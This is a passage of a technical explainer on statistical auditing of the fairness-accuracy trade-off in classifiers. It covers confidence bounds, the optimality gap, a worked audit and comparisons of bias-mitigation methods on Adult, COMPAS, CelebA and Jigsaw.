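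$$f'_k = s_k(\lambda)\, f_k + m_k(\lambda)$$

The effect of this adjustment depends on where it is applied. For CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, Taufiq and colleagues adjust several layers of the network. For Jigsaw, a collection of online comments, they adjust the 768 numbers that a language model uses to summarise each comment. In both cases, a new weight can change which people or comments score higher than others.

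For Adult and COMPAS, the reference model is a logistic regression, whose score $z$ is a weighted sum of the features. The weight $\lambda$ only rescales and shifts this score, and the model gives a positive prediction when $s(\lambda)z + m(\lambda) > 0$. When $s(\lambda)$ is positive, this is the same as $z > -m(\lambda)/s(\lambda)$, so changing $\lambda$ only moves the cut-off along one fixed ranking of people. A logistic regression trained separately at a high $\lambda$ could do more, for example by relying less on a feature that differs between the groups.

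Dosovitskiy and Djolonga proved that, if the single network is large enough, it does as well at every weight as networks trained separately for each one. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to verify whether a network is large enough, and a model that can only shift its cut-off seems unlikely to meet this condition in general.

### Tracing the curve

After training, the auditor feeds the same network a series of weights without retraining it. Each weight gives a classifier with its own accuracy and gap on the calibration data, and together these points form an estimate of the trade-off curve.

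The estimate can have holes in it. Wei and Niethammer (2020), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, point out that most methods that intervene during training minimise an error plus a weighted unfairness term, and that such a sum cannot reach some of the best models. Suppose three classifiers are available:

| | Error | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.02 |

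None of A, B and C is suboptimal, because each reduction in the gap comes with some loss of accuracy. But B has a lower weighted sum than A only when the weight is above 0.375, and a lower sum than C only when the weight is below 0.2. No weight meets both conditions, so training never selects B. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) describes the same limitation in a problem that balances two kinds of fairness.

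Wei and Niethammer instead minimise the larger of the two weighted terms, each measured from its own best achievable value. This can recover classifiers like B and takes no more computing. Taufiq and colleagues use the ordinary sum, so for an auditor who needs an accuracy of 0.87, the smallest gap found would be A's 0.20, although B achieves 0.12. The resulting range is still correct but wider than necessary. The reference model also changes smoothly with the weight, so between A and C it may pass through classifiers that are worse than B.

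### The upper end

Let $h$ be the reference model at one fixed weight. From the calibration data, the auditor computes a lower confidence bound $L_{acc}$ on its accuracy and an upper confidence bound $U_{fair}$ on its fairness violation. Each bound may fail with probability at most $\alpha/2$, which is 2.5% for a 95% range. Taufiq and colleagues prove that

$$P\big(\tau^*(L_{acc}) \leq U_{fair}\big) \geq 1-\alpha$$

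The proof uses the union bound. The probability that at least one of the two bounds fails is at most the sum of their separate probabilities of failing, here $\alpha$, even though both bounds come from the same data. If both bounds hold, $h$ has an accuracy of at least $L_{acc}$, so it is one of the models over which $\tau^*(L_{acc})$ takes the minimum. That minimum is therefore no larger than $h$'s own violation, which is no larger than $U_{fair}$.

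This argument holds for any model in the model class, however well it was trained. A badly trained network gives a valid upper end, but one so high that few models would exceed it.

The auditor usually wants the range at a particular accuracy threshold $\psi$. To get it, the auditor looks for a weight at which $L_{acc}$ is at least $\psi$. The trade-off curve never falls as the threshold rises, so

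$$\tau^*(\psi) \leq \tau^*(L_{acc}) \leq U_{fair}$$

With 2,000 calibration records and the most cautious of the interval methods described below, $L_{acc}$ is the measured accuracy minus 0.03. For a threshold of 0.85, the auditor therefore needs a setting with a measured accuracy of at least 0.88. If no setting of the reference model reaches that accuracy, the method gives no useful upper end at that threshold.

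The guarantee applies to a weight fixed before anyone looks at the calibration data, so searching for a suitable weight weakens it. An auditor who tries many weights and keeps the one with the smallest $U_{fair}$ may be selecting a lucky result, like the team in the previous section that picked the best of 20 classifiers. Taufiq and colleagues state their guarantee as an average over calibration samples, and the threshold varies between samples because $L_{acc}$ depends on the data. This is weaker than a guarantee that covers every point on the curve at once.

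An auditor can fix this by listing the weights in advance and dividing $\alpha$ among them. With 40 weights and the same cautious intervals, the margins become about 41% wider. The auditor can instead choose the weight on one part of the held-out data and compute the bounds on the rest. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026) face a similar problem in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, because they prove their threshold results for a fixed weight. They use separate samples to estimate the classification thresholds and to measure error and unfairness. For a related problem, in which one model must serve several groups, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, derive bounds that hold along the entire curve at once.

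### The lower end

The curve is the smallest violation that any model in the class achieves, so a lower bound on the reference model's violation is not a lower bound on the curve. If the reference model has a gap of 0.20, another model with the same accuracy might have a gap of 0.05, and even a very precise measurement of the reference model's gap would not reveal it.

Taufiq and colleagues therefore define the optimality gap, the amount by which the reference model's violation exceeds the curve at the same accuracy:

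$$\Delta(h) = \Phi(h) - \tau^*(\mathrm{acc}(h)) \geq 0$$

Now let $U_{acc}$ be an upper confidence bound on the model's accuracy and $L_{fair}$ a lower confidence bound on its violation, again with a failure probability of at most $\alpha/2$ each. Then

$$P\big(\tau^*(U_{acc}) \geq L_{fair} - \Delta(h)\big) \geq 1-\alpha$$

By the union bound, both confidence bounds hold with probability at least $1-\alpha$. When they do, the model's violation, which equals $\tau^*(\mathrm{acc}(h)) + \Delta(h)$, is at least $L_{fair}$, so $\tau^*(\mathrm{acc}(h))$ is at least $L_{fair} - \Delta(h)$. The true accuracy is at most $U_{acc}$ and the curve never falls, so $\tau^*(U_{acc}) \ge \tau^*(\mathrm{acc}(h)) \ge L_{fair} - \Delta(h)$.

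For a chosen threshold $\psi$, the auditor looks for a weight at which $U_{acc}$ is no higher than $\psi$. The two ends of the range therefore usually come from different settings of the reference model, a more accurate one for the upper end and a less accurate one for the lower. For both ends to hold simultaneously with 95% confidence, the auditor has to divide the 5% chance of error equally among the four bounds, allowing each to fail with probability 1.25%.

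The optimality gap is unknown, and an auditor cannot determine it from calibration data from the reference model alone. If the gap is as large as $L_{fair}$, the lower end of the range drops to zero and is uninformative.

### Guessing the optimality gap

Taufiq and colleagues estimate the missing number, $\Delta$, with a sensitivity analysis. They train a few additional networks in the ordinary way, each at one randomly chosen weight. For every setting of the reference model, they look for an additional network that is at least as accurate on the calibration data and has a smaller fairness violation, and record the difference in violation. The largest difference across all settings is their estimate of $\Delta$, and they lower the whole lower end of the range by that amount. If no additional network does better than the reference model, the estimate is zero and the range stays the same.

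Two additional networks were usually enough in the experiments. With them, the method takes about five hours by the rough averages above, or roughly a thirteenth of the time needed for 40 separate networks.

The adjustment can matter a lot. On Adult, with equalized odds, almost no results should have fallen below the unadjusted lower end, but 54% of those from separately trained networks did, as did 15% of those from KDE-fair, a mitigation method that uses a different smooth approximation of the gap. Adjusting with two additional networks left no results below the lower end, and using five changed nothing further. Across the 12 combinations of dataset and fairness criterion in the main results, the adjustment moved the lower end in only two, both on Adult. This may be because the reference model for Adult can only shift its cut-off, although the COMPAS model has the same design and needed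 no adjustment.

One result for COMPAS does not fit this account. For equalized odds, Taufiq and colleagues report that 80% of the results from separately trained networks lay below the lower end of the range, and that this did not change with two or five additional networks. If so many separately trained networks were better than the reference model, a sample of five should almost certainly have included one and lowered the range. They attribute the lack of change to the reference model's better performance, which contradicts the 80%. The 80% may be a misprint, since a separate tally for the same dataset and criterion, with a different type of interval, gives 10%.

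Even when it works as intended, the procedure finds only those faults in the reference model that the additional networks don't share. All of the networks use the same training data and the same smooth loss. If minimizing that loss leads them all away from the best classifiers, the guess for $\Delta$ will be too small. Two networks at random weights may also not cover a region of the curve where the reference model does badly. The 95% confidence in the lower end therefore depends on the assumption that the true optimality gap is no larger than the guess. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the value as a way to "encode our belief" about the reference model.

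An auditor can improve the guess for $\Delta$ over time. If any model, no matter who trained it, has a fairness violation clearly below the lower end of the range, that is evidence that $\Delta$ was too small.

### Does more training data close the gap?

Taufiq and colleagues also prove a theorem about how the optimality gap shrinks. With $n$ training records, and with high probability,

$$\Delta(h) \leq \tilde{O}(n^{-r}), \qquad 0 < r \leq \tfrac{1}{2}$$

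The notation $\tilde{O}$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. In the best case, $r = 1/2$, four times as much training data halves the bound. The bound holds because, with enough data, accuracy and fairness violation on the training set are close to their population values for all models in the class at once. The model that is best on the training set is then at most slightly worse than the one that is best on the population.

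The theorem has three main assumptions. One is that the model class is not too flexible for the amount of data. Taufiq and colleagues measure flexibility by Rademacher complexity, which describes how well the class can fit random labels, and require it to shrink at least as fast as $n^{-r}$. This holds with $r = 1/2$ for many common classes, including neural networks with bounded parameters.

The theorem also assumes that the trade-off curve has a limited slope, so a small rise in the accuracy threshold cannot cause a large rise in the smallest achievable violation. The hand-drawn curve for the invented bank meets this assumption, with a slope of at most 2. But the assumption generally conflicts with the convention that the curve equals 1 wherever no model reaches the threshold. If the most accurate model in a class has an accuracy of 0.86 and a gap of 0.30, the curve jumps from 0.30 to 1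 just above 0.86. The assumption can then hold only below that point, so the theorem gives no guarantee for models at the very top of the accuracy range.

The theorem's hardest assumption to satisfy is that the model exactly minimises the real fairness violation on the training data, subject to a minimum real accuracy. The reference model instead approximately minimises a smooth loss, averaged over many weights. More data does not correct a misleading smooth loss or a network too simple to adapt to every weight, so the theorem gives a reason for optimism about large datasets but no value of $\Delta$ that an auditor could use.

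Taufiq and colleagues checked the method on artificial data for which they could calculate the true curve. Each person has one feature, which averages 0 in one group and 1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The label is positive when the feature exceeds 0.5, except that a random 10% of labels are reversed. Group and outcome are therefore closely linked, and the most accurate rule has an accuracy of 0.90 and a demographic parity gap of 0.99. The researchers trained the reference model on 5,000 records, computed ranges from 2,000 more, and found the true curve by trying a fine grid of cut-offs on 500,000 records. All four types of interval they tried contained the true curve, and the optimality gap shrank as they added training data.

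This was an easy test, however, because with a single feature every sensible classifier is a cut-off on that feature, and the reference model can adjust that cut-off. The test confirms that the calculations work when the reference model is nearly optimal, but it doesn't show how large the optimality gap is when separately trained networks could rank people differently.

### Bounds on a fairness violation

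Computing either end of the range requires confidence bounds on both accuracy and the fairness violation. Accuracy is simple to bound because it is an average of one value per person, 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for an incorrect one. But the demographic parity gap is the difference between two averages, each over a different group of people. Taufiq and colleagues describe two ways to bound it.

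The auditor can compute a separate interval for each group's selection rate, each with a failure probability of $\alpha/2$, and combine them. The highest plausible difference is the top of the first interval minus the bottom of the second, and the lowest is the bottom of the first minus the top of the second. This uses every record, but it allows for the unlikely case in which one rate is at the top of its interval and the other is at the bottom.

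Alternatively, the auditor can pair each person in the smaller group with a randomly chosen person in the larger one, using nobody twice. Each pair gives a difference in decisions of −1, 0 or 1, and these differences average to the signed gap. The auditor then needs only one interval, but must discard everyone in the larger group who is left unpaired.

The better method depends on the group sizes. With 300 people in each group and Hoeffding intervals (explained below), the separate method gives a margin of 0.17 on either side of the measured gap, and pairing gives 0.16. With 570 people in one group and 30 in the other, the separate method gives 0.33, while pairing, which discards 540 people, gives 0.50.

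In both cases, the auditor computes the interval for the signed gap and takes the absolute value only at the end, so an interval from −0.03 to 0.23 becomes 0 to 0.23. For equal opportunity, the auditor applies the same steps only to people with a positive outcome. Equalized odds involves two signed differences, which can cancel in the single sum that Taufiq and colleagues suggest using. An auditor can avoid this by computing an interval for each difference, dividing $\alpha$ between the two intervals, and averaging the absolute values.

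### Choosing the type of interval

Taufiq and colleagues compare four standard ways to turn an average into a confidence interval. The table shows the two-sided 95% margins for two examples from the previous section, an accuracy of 0.855 measured on 600 people and a demographic parity gap of 0.10 with 300 people per group. The first two rows use pairing for the gap.

| Method | Margin for accuracy | Margin for gap | Does it cover the true value 95% of the time? |
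|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | ±0.055 | ±0.16 | Yes, at any sample size |
| Bernstein | ±0.041 | ±0.12 | Yes, at any sample size, if the variance is known |
| Normal approximation | ±0.028 | ±0.08 | Approximately, in large samples |
| Bootstrap | about ±0.03 | about ±0.08 | Approximately, in large samples |

Hoeffding's inequality requires only independent observations that lie between known limits. For accuracy on $n$ people, the margin is

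$$\delta = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2}{\alpha}}$$

The Hoeffding formula doesn't use how much the observations vary, so its intervals must be wide enough for the worst case. In this example, an auditor would need about four times as many people to make the Hoeffding margin for the gap as narrow as the one from the normal approximation.

Bernstein's inequality uses the variance, so it gives narrower intervals when the variance is small. The results of a classifier that is right 95% of the time vary much less than those of one that is right half the time. However, an auditor rarely knows the variance, and substituting an estimate from the calibration data makes the guarantee approximate. Another version of the inequality accounts for the estimation and holds at any sample size, but with 300 pairs its margin would be about 0.19, wider than Hoeffding's.

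The normal approximation and the bootstrap usually give similar intervals, which are the narrowest of the four methods, but neither has a coverage guarantee at a fixed sample size. They are least reliable when a group is small or the true gap is close to zero.

Taufiq and colleagues describe the Hoeffding intervals on Adult as conservative and the normal ones as informative. The three types other than Hoeffding remained informative with as few as 500 calibration records for COMPAS and 1,000 for the other datasets. They used Bernstein intervals for their main comparison of mitigation methods, which is a reasonable compromise when groups have hundreds of members. Hoeffding intervals are safer for a group of 30, but the resulting range may be too wide for an auditor to fault any model.

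The auditor has to choose a method before seeing the results. If the auditor computes all four and reports the one that supports a particular verdict, the 95% confidence level no longer holds for that verdict.

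## How does an auditor read a model against the range?

The auditor measures the model's accuracy and fairness violation, then checks where the violation falls relative to the permissible range at that accuracy. Taufiq and colleagues call a violation above the range suboptimal, one inside it permissible and one below it unlikely. "Permissible" is only a statistical label and doesn't mean that a disparity is morally or legally acceptable.

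### Above, inside and below

The upper end of the range comes from an existing classifier, the reference model at one of its settings. If the audited model's violation is above that upper end, the auditor can point to this classifier as an alternative that appears to be at least as accurate, has an apparently smaller violation, and could be used right away. Poor training of the reference model does not undermine this finding.

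The audited model doesn't have to belong to the model class. If a bank uses a decision tree and the reference model is a neural network, the auditor has still found a better classifier, but the bank's model may be worse because it is a tree rather than because of the mitigation method.

If a model's result falls inside the range, the auditor can't tell whether the model is on the trade-off curve or well above it, because the curve probably passes somewhere through the range.

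When a result falls below the range, the range is usually wrong, either because the measurement was lucky or because the guess at the optimality gap was too small. A model from outside the class can also fall below the range, because the curve applies only to models in the class. An auditor should also check whether the developer trained on the calibration records, which would make the model look better than it is.

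### Giving the audited model the benefit of the doubt

The range allows for sampling error in the reference model's results but not in the audited model's, so an unlucky sample can push a good model above the range. In their main comparison, Taufiq and colleagues place each model on the chart at its measured accuracy and violation, as if both numbers were exact. An appendix gives a stricter rule that also accounts for this error.

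Under the stricter rule, the auditor computes an upper confidence bound on the audited model's accuracy, $U'_{acc}$, and a lower confidence bound on its violation, $L'_{fair}$. Each may fail with probability at most $\alpha/2$. Together they describe the model's best case, the highest plausible accuracy with the lowest plausible violation. The auditor flags the model only if this best case lies above the range. In terms of a single setting $h$ of the reference model, with accuracy bound $L_{acc}$ and violation bound $U_{fair}$, the two conditions are

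$$L_{acc} \geq U'_{acc} \quad \text{and} \quad U_{fair} < L'_{fair}$$

If all four bounds hold, then for the audited model $h'$

$$\mathrm{acc}(h) \geq L_{acc} \geq U'_{acc} \geq \mathrm{acc}(h') \quad \text{and} \quad \Phi(h) \leq U_{fair} < L'_{fair} \leq \Phi(h')$$

The reference setting is then at least as accurate and has a smaller violation, which makes $h'$ suboptimal by definition. (Taufiq and colleagues print their conclusion as $\Phi(h') \geq \tau^*(\mathrm{acc}(h'))$, which is true of every model in the class. Their argument supports the strict inequality, and they evidently mean it.)

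Each of the four bounds fails with probability at most 2.5%, so the chance that any of them fails is at most 10%. The confidence is therefore $1-2\alpha$, or 90%, not the 95% attached to the range. This holds even if the auditor tests both models on the same records.

### A worked audit

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an auditor has 2,000 calibration records, 1,200 from one group and 800 from the other, and uses the demographic parity gap with normal-approximation bounds. Each bound is 1.96 standard errors from the measured value. The auditor has results for two settings of the reference model, A and B, and wants to judge two classifiers, P and Q.

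| | Selection rates | Accuracy | Gap | Bound on accuracy | Bound on gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 30% and 22% | 0.850 | 0.080 | at least 0.834 | at most 0.119 |
| Setting B | 36% and 23% | 0.863 | 0.130 | at least 0.848 | at most 0.170 |
| Classifier P | 38% and 22% | 0.830 | 0.160 | at most 0.8465 | at least 0.120 |
| Classifier Q | 46% and 22% | 0.830 | 0.240 | at most 0.8465 | at least 0.200 |

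For setting A, the standard error of the accuracy is $\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.15 / 2000} \approx 0.008$, so the lower bound on accuracy is 0.834. The standard error of the gap is about 0.020, so the upper bound on the gap is 0.119. The trade-off curve is therefore at most 0.119 at any accuracy of 0.834 or lower.

The auditor does not flag classifier P, although it looks suboptimal against setting A. P's measured accuracy of 0.830 is below A's 0.834, and its measured gap of 0.160 is well above A's 0.119. But P's accuracy could plausibly be as high as 0.8465, and A is only sure to reach 0.834, so the auditor compares P with setting B, which reaches 0.848. P's gap could be as low as 0.120, which is not above 0.170, the upper end of the range at B.

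Classifier Q has the same accuracy and a gap of 0.240. At best, Q has an accuracy of 0.8465 and a gap of 0.200, which is above B's bound of 0.170. The auditor flags Q and can name setting B as the better classifier. Q's gap exceeds B's by 0.110 as measured, and by at least 0.030 if all four bounds hold. A careful auditor would report both differences, since the 90% confidence covers only the smaller one.

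The rule also applies in reverse to models below the range. Suppose another network of the same class has an accuracy of 0.895 and a gap of 0.040. Its worst case is an accuracy of 0.882 with a gap of 0.079. Setting B's accuracy is at most 0.878 and its gap is at least 0.090, so the new network is better on both measures even in its own worst case. B's optimality gap must therefore be at least 0.01. If the auditor had assumed a smaller optimality gap, they should move the lower end of the range down. The new network can also serve as a reference in later audits.

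### What the rule misses

In this example, the auditor can flag a model only if a reference setting beats it by about 0.03 in measured accuracy and about 0.08 in measured gap. Because of the accuracy margin, if the most accurate reference setting scores 0.870, the auditor cannot flag a model that scores above about 0.84, even one that approves nearly everyone in one group and hardly anyone in the other. Models trained for accuracy alone will often score this high. Four times as many records would halve both margins, but the auditor still could not flag a model whose accuracy is close to that of the most accurate reference setting.

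In exchange, false flags are much rarer than the 10% limit suggests. To flag a model wrongly, the auditor must get the order of the two accuracies or of the two gaps wrong, by enough that sampling error exceeds the sum of both models' margins. With equal standard errors and separate samples, that takes an error of about 2.8 standard errors of the difference, which has a chance of roughly 1 in 360. Even with two comparisons that could go wrong, the chance of a false flag stays below 1%. It is usually lower still when both models are tested on the same records, because their errors tend to move together.

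The rule is cautious because it treats the two models' errors as unrelated. A paired comparison, described earlier for two mitigation methods, would give narrower intervals. Suppose P and setting A disagree about 10% of the people in each group. The difference in accuracy is then 0.020 ± 0.014, and the difference in gap is 0.080 ± 0.028. Neither interval includes zero, so the auditor could conclude with 95% confidence that setting A is both more accurate and fairer than P, which passed under the best-case rule. If the two models disagreed about much more than a fifth of people, the interval for accuracy would include zero.

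### Choosing the setting after seeing the data

The 90% confidence in the verdict on Q holds only if the auditor chose setting B before looking at the calibration data. Searching for a suitable setting weakens the guarantee, as the previous section explained. The best-case rule can lead to such a search, because an auditor who finds that Q's accuracy could be as high as 0.8465 then looks for a setting whose lower bound reaches that level.

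If the auditor considers 20 settings, each with a 5% chance that one of its two bounds fails, the chance of at least one failure could be as high as 100%, so there is no guarantee that all the bounds hold. The real risk is surely much smaller, because neighbouring settings classify almost everybody alike, so they share most of their errors. But the proofs behind the range don't establish how much smaller it is.

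One remedy, already mentioned, is to list the settings in advance and divide $\alpha$ among them. With $K$ settings, each bound may fail with probability at most $\alpha/(2K)$, and all $2K$ bounds then hold at once with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The auditor can search the list freely and use, at every accuracy threshold $\psi$, the smallest violation bound among the settings that are sure to reach it:

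$$u(\psi) = \min\{U_k : L_k \geq \psi\}$$

Here $L_k$ and $U_k$ are the accuracy and violation bounds of setting $k$, and $u(\psi)$ is 1 where no setting qualifies. This upper end is valid at all thresholds at once, so the auditor can draw it as a line across the chart and compare any number of models with it.

For Hoeffding intervals, the accuracy margin with $n$ records becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2K}{\alpha}}$$

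With 2,000 records, going from one setting to 20 widens the margin from 0.030 to 0.041. Even 1,000 settings would widen it only to 0.051, because $K$ appears inside a logarithm.

That is enough to overturn the verdict on Q. With normal-approximation bounds and 20 settings, each bound moves from 1.96 to about 3.02 standard errors from the measured value. B's lower bound on accuracy then falls to 0.840, below Q's best case of 0.8465. The flag would survive only if another setting on the list had a measured accuracy of at least 0.870 and a gap below about 0.14, a demanding condition given that B has an accuracy of 0.863 with a gap of 0.130. Even if the list contained only A and B, B's lower bound on accuracy would be 0.8458, still slightly below Q's best case.

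An auditor should therefore keep the list short and aim for settings clearly more accurate than the audited model, guided by the developer's reported accuracy or separate validation data. The other remedy is to choose the setting on half of the calibration records and compute its bounds on the rest, which widens the reference model's margins by 41%. Under the normal approximation, those margins are still narrower than the ones from a list of more than about nine settings.

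Sharma and colleagues distinguish the same two cases for their own estimate of the best possible trade-off. A union bound works for weights on a fixed grid. But their algorithm chooses each new weight based on the gap it estimated at the previous one, and they acknowledge that a union bound is not directly valid for weights chosen this way. They suggest bounding the largest error over all weights at once, which may be feasible because their classifiers differ only in their cut-offs.

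The reference models for Adult and COMPAS also only move a cut-off along one ranking of people, so a similar shortcut should work for them. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds a group's selection rate at every cut-off at once, with the same margin as a two-sided Hoeffding interval for one cut-off. Accuracy needs a slightly wider margin because it combines people with positive and negative outcomes. The shortcut does not apply directly to CelebA and Jigsaw, where a new weight can reorder people.

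Liu and Molinari (2024), in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, analyze the whole curve as one object. They describe it through a support function, which records how far the set of achievable results extends in each direction, and work out how the estimation error behaves in large samples, across all directions at once. They use this to test whether a less discriminatory alternative to an existing algorithm exists. They also estimate the distance from that algorithm to the fairest point on the curve, which shows an auditor how much fairer the algorithm could be.

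Auditing many models creates a separate multiplicity problem. The auditor needs only one error allowance for the range, however many models are compared with it, but each model adds two bounds that can also be wrong. If the auditor allows a 5% chance of error for each of ten models and another 5% for the range, the chance of at least one false flag is only guaranteed to be at most 55%. Dividing a single 5% allowance among the ten models lowers this limit to 10%.

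### Why passing proves little

An auditor who finds a model inside the range has not found a fault, but the model may still have one. Suppose the reference model has another setting with an accuracy of 0.830 and a gap of 0.050. The bounds for that setting are an accuracy of at most 0.8465 and a gap of at least 0.011, so the range at an accuracy of 0.848 runs from about 0.01 to 0.17. A model with a gap of 0.16 at that accuracy would be inside the range, even though another model in the class might have almost no gap at the same accuracy.

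To show that a model is close to optimal, an auditor would have to show that even its worst case lies near the lower end of the range. The lower end depends on the guess at the optimality gap, so the conclusion would be no more reliable than that guess.

Small samples make passing easier. With 200 calibration records instead of 2,000, all the margins would be about three times as wide. The auditor could then flag a model only if a reference setting were about 0.10 more accurate, so hardly any model would fail. A developer who supplies the calibration data therefore has a reason to supply little of it. The auditor can counter this by stating the smallest shortfall the audit could have detected, which is about 0.08 in the example, and by reporting a model inside the range as "not shown to be suboptimal" instead of "passed".

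Some audit designs treat a failure to detect unfairness as a positive result. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) tests whether performance disparities are zero across several groups and issues a "certificate of fairness" if the test does not reject that hypothesis. Under such a rule, the invented bank from the start could earn a certificate for equal opportunity because the 95% interval for its gap, −0.03 to 0.23, includes zero, even though it also includes a gap of 0.20. A regulator who wants a certificate to be evidence that the gap is small should instead require the whole interval to lie within a tolerance.

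### One model is not a method

The flag on Q applies to one trained classifier. Its developer may have used a good mitigation method with an unlucky random seed, a poor learning rate or badly prepared features, which earlier examples showed can change the result. If the method is post-processing, the cause may also be the base classifier whose outputs it adjusts, which somebody else may have trained badly. The best-case rule cannot separate these causes because its bounds account only for the choice of calibration records.

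The cause hardly matters to a bank deciding whether to keep Q, but a researcher judging the method has to train it several times, with settings tuned for it, and count how often the auditor's rule flags the result. If nine of ten runs end up above the range, that suggests a problem with the method or the researcher's implementation. A single run above the range suggests bad luck in training, which a user could avoid by training a few versions and choosing among them on validation data.

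The number of settings a researcher tries for a method also matters. Most mitigation methods have a fairness weight or tolerance, and each value gives a different model. A method can be well above the curve at a high weight and on it at a low one, and the gap at the high weight doesn't affect a user who needs only the low one. An auditor who reports a single share of flagged models for a method should therefore also say at which accuracies the flags occurred.

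### Fixed limits or a range for each dataset

Many audits compare a model's gap with a fixed limit instead of a range. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026), for example, an auditor sends records to a deployed classifier one at a time and declares it compliant if its violation is no larger than a regulatory tolerance. The auditor aims to reach a reliable decision with as few queries as possible.

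The best-known fixed limit is the four-fifths rule in US employment law. As a rule of thumb, a selection procedure shows adverse impact if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The rule uses the ratio of selection rates, while the demographic parity gap is their difference, so the two can give different results. For example, selection rates of 95% and 77% pass the rule with a gap of 0.18, but rates of 5% and 3% fail it with a gap of 0.02.

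The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978 and which are now losing official support. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the guidelines' disparate impact framework was inconsistent with Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. The Office of Personnel Management removed references to them from its regulations on July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent a proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the official schedule projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027.

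Taufiq and colleagues reject fixed limits for a different reason, which their example of two crime datasets illustrates. How much accuracy a model must give up to be fairer depends on the data. Their experiments support this. Near-zero fairness violations were much easier to reach on Jigsaw than on COMPAS, and on CelebA the demographic parity gap rose sharply once accuracy passed 90%.

In the worked audit, the four-fifths rule and the best-case rule both flag Q, but only the four-fifths rule flags P. P's selection rates of 38% and 22% have a ratio of 0.58, far below 0.8. Settings A and B also fail the four-fifths rule, with ratios of 0.73 and 0.64. A developer could fairly object to a limit that even the reference model does not meet at these accuracies.

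A bank can always meet a limit on the demographic parity gap by approving everyone, which makes the gap zero. The limit can become impossible to meet only when it is combined with a minimum accuracy, and the bank usually chooses that minimum. If the bank insists on an accuracy of 0.86 instead of 0.83, the smallest achievable gap may be larger, which would make the bank's own gap look more reasonable. An auditor who accepts the accuracy threshold without asking what it is for lets the bank largely decide how small a gap counts as achievable.

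The method is also better at refuting a claim that a limit can't be met than at proving one, because the lower end of the range depends on a guess at the optimality gap and the upper end does not. If the bank says that a limit of 0.12 would ruin its model, the auditor can use the upper end to answer that setting A is sure to reach an accuracy of 0.834 with a gap of at most 0.119. If the bank says that no model with an accuracy of 0.88 can meet a limit of 0.05, it is relying on the lower end, and so on that guess.

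A more serious objection to data-specific ranges is that they carry over any bias in the data. Suppose people in two equally large groups commit offences at the same rate, but the police watch one group more closely, so the records show offences by 40% of that group and 20% of the other. A classifier that predicted the records perfectly would have a gap of 0.20. By the same arithmetic as for the invented bank, even a developer with perfect foresight could not reduce the gap below 0.10 while keeping an accuracy of 0.95. The permissible range would then start at roughly 0.10 or higher, so an auditor would not fault a disparity created by uneven policing. Checking accuracy would not reveal the problem, because the auditor measures it against the same records.

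Taufiq and colleagues say that fairness guidelines should take a dataset's underlying biases into account, but their range treats bias only as a reason to expect a larger gap. A fixed limit stays the same however distorted the records are, so the model fails. Somebody then has to ask whether to retrain the model, correct the records or stop using the classifier, although the failure itself does not show which is right.

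An auditor can use both standards, because the range helps to show whether the developer passed over a better model, while the fixed limit is how much disparity a regulator will tolerate. An honest auditor would report that the audit did not show P to be suboptimal under the best-case rule, and that P selects one group at little more than half the rate of the other.

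## What did the ranges show about existing mitigation methods?

Taufiq and colleagues compared seven mitigation methods with the permissible range on four datasets. They flagged 45% of one method's models as suboptimal and only 3% of another's. The methods clearly differed, but a method's result depended heavily on the dataset, and some of the published figures are inconsistent with each other.

### The experiment

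They used 10% of each dataset as calibration data:

| Dataset | Records | What the model predicts | Groups compared | Calibration records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 people | Income above $50,000 | Men and women | about 4,900 |
| COMPAS | 6,172 defendants | Reoffending | African American or not | about 620 |
| CelebA | 202,599 photographs | Whether the person is smiling | Men and women | about 20,300 |
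| Jigsaw | 107,106 comments | Whether the comment is toxic | Comments about men and about women | about 10,700 |

For each dataset they computed 95% ranges for the demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds gaps, which makes 12 combinations. They then tested these methods:

- Adversarial training adds a second network that tries to guess a person's group from the classifier's score, and trains the classifier to make guessing hard.
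- The randomized threshold optimizer is a post-processing method that adjusts the outputs of a finished classifier to meet a fairness limit.
- The reductions method turns the fairness problem into a series of ordinary classification problems in which some mistakes cost more than others.
- KDE-fair uses kernel density estimation, which fits a smooth curve to the distribution of scores, to approximate the gap in a form that gradient descent can reduce.
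- The linear regularizer adds a penalty for the difference between the groups' average raw scores.
- The log-sigmoid regularizer does the same with the logarithm of the sigmoid of each score.
- "Separate" networks use the sigmoid itself, as the reference model does, but each is trained at a single fairness weight.

Each method produced about 40 models per experiment, with different fairness weights or limits. The randomized threshold optimizer's 40 models were all adjustments of one base classifier.

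### How many models fell short

The second column of this table gives the headline share of models above the range. The third gives a plain average of the shares that Taufiq and colleagues report for each combination of dataset and gap. The last gives their results under the best-case rule, which also allows for sampling error in the audited model.

| Method | Headline share | Average of the detailed shares | Share under the best-case rule |
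|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Randomized threshold optimizer | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Log-sigmoid regularizer | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Reductions | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Linear regularizer | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| KDE-fair | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Separate | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Allowing for the model's own sampling error removes more than half of the flags for adversarial training but only about a quarter of those for the log-sigmoid regularizer. Adversarial training therefore moves from worst to third worst. The three highest shares under the best-case rule differ by at most 0.05, and their reported margins range from 0.04 to 0.10, so the experiment does not establish which of these three methods is worst.

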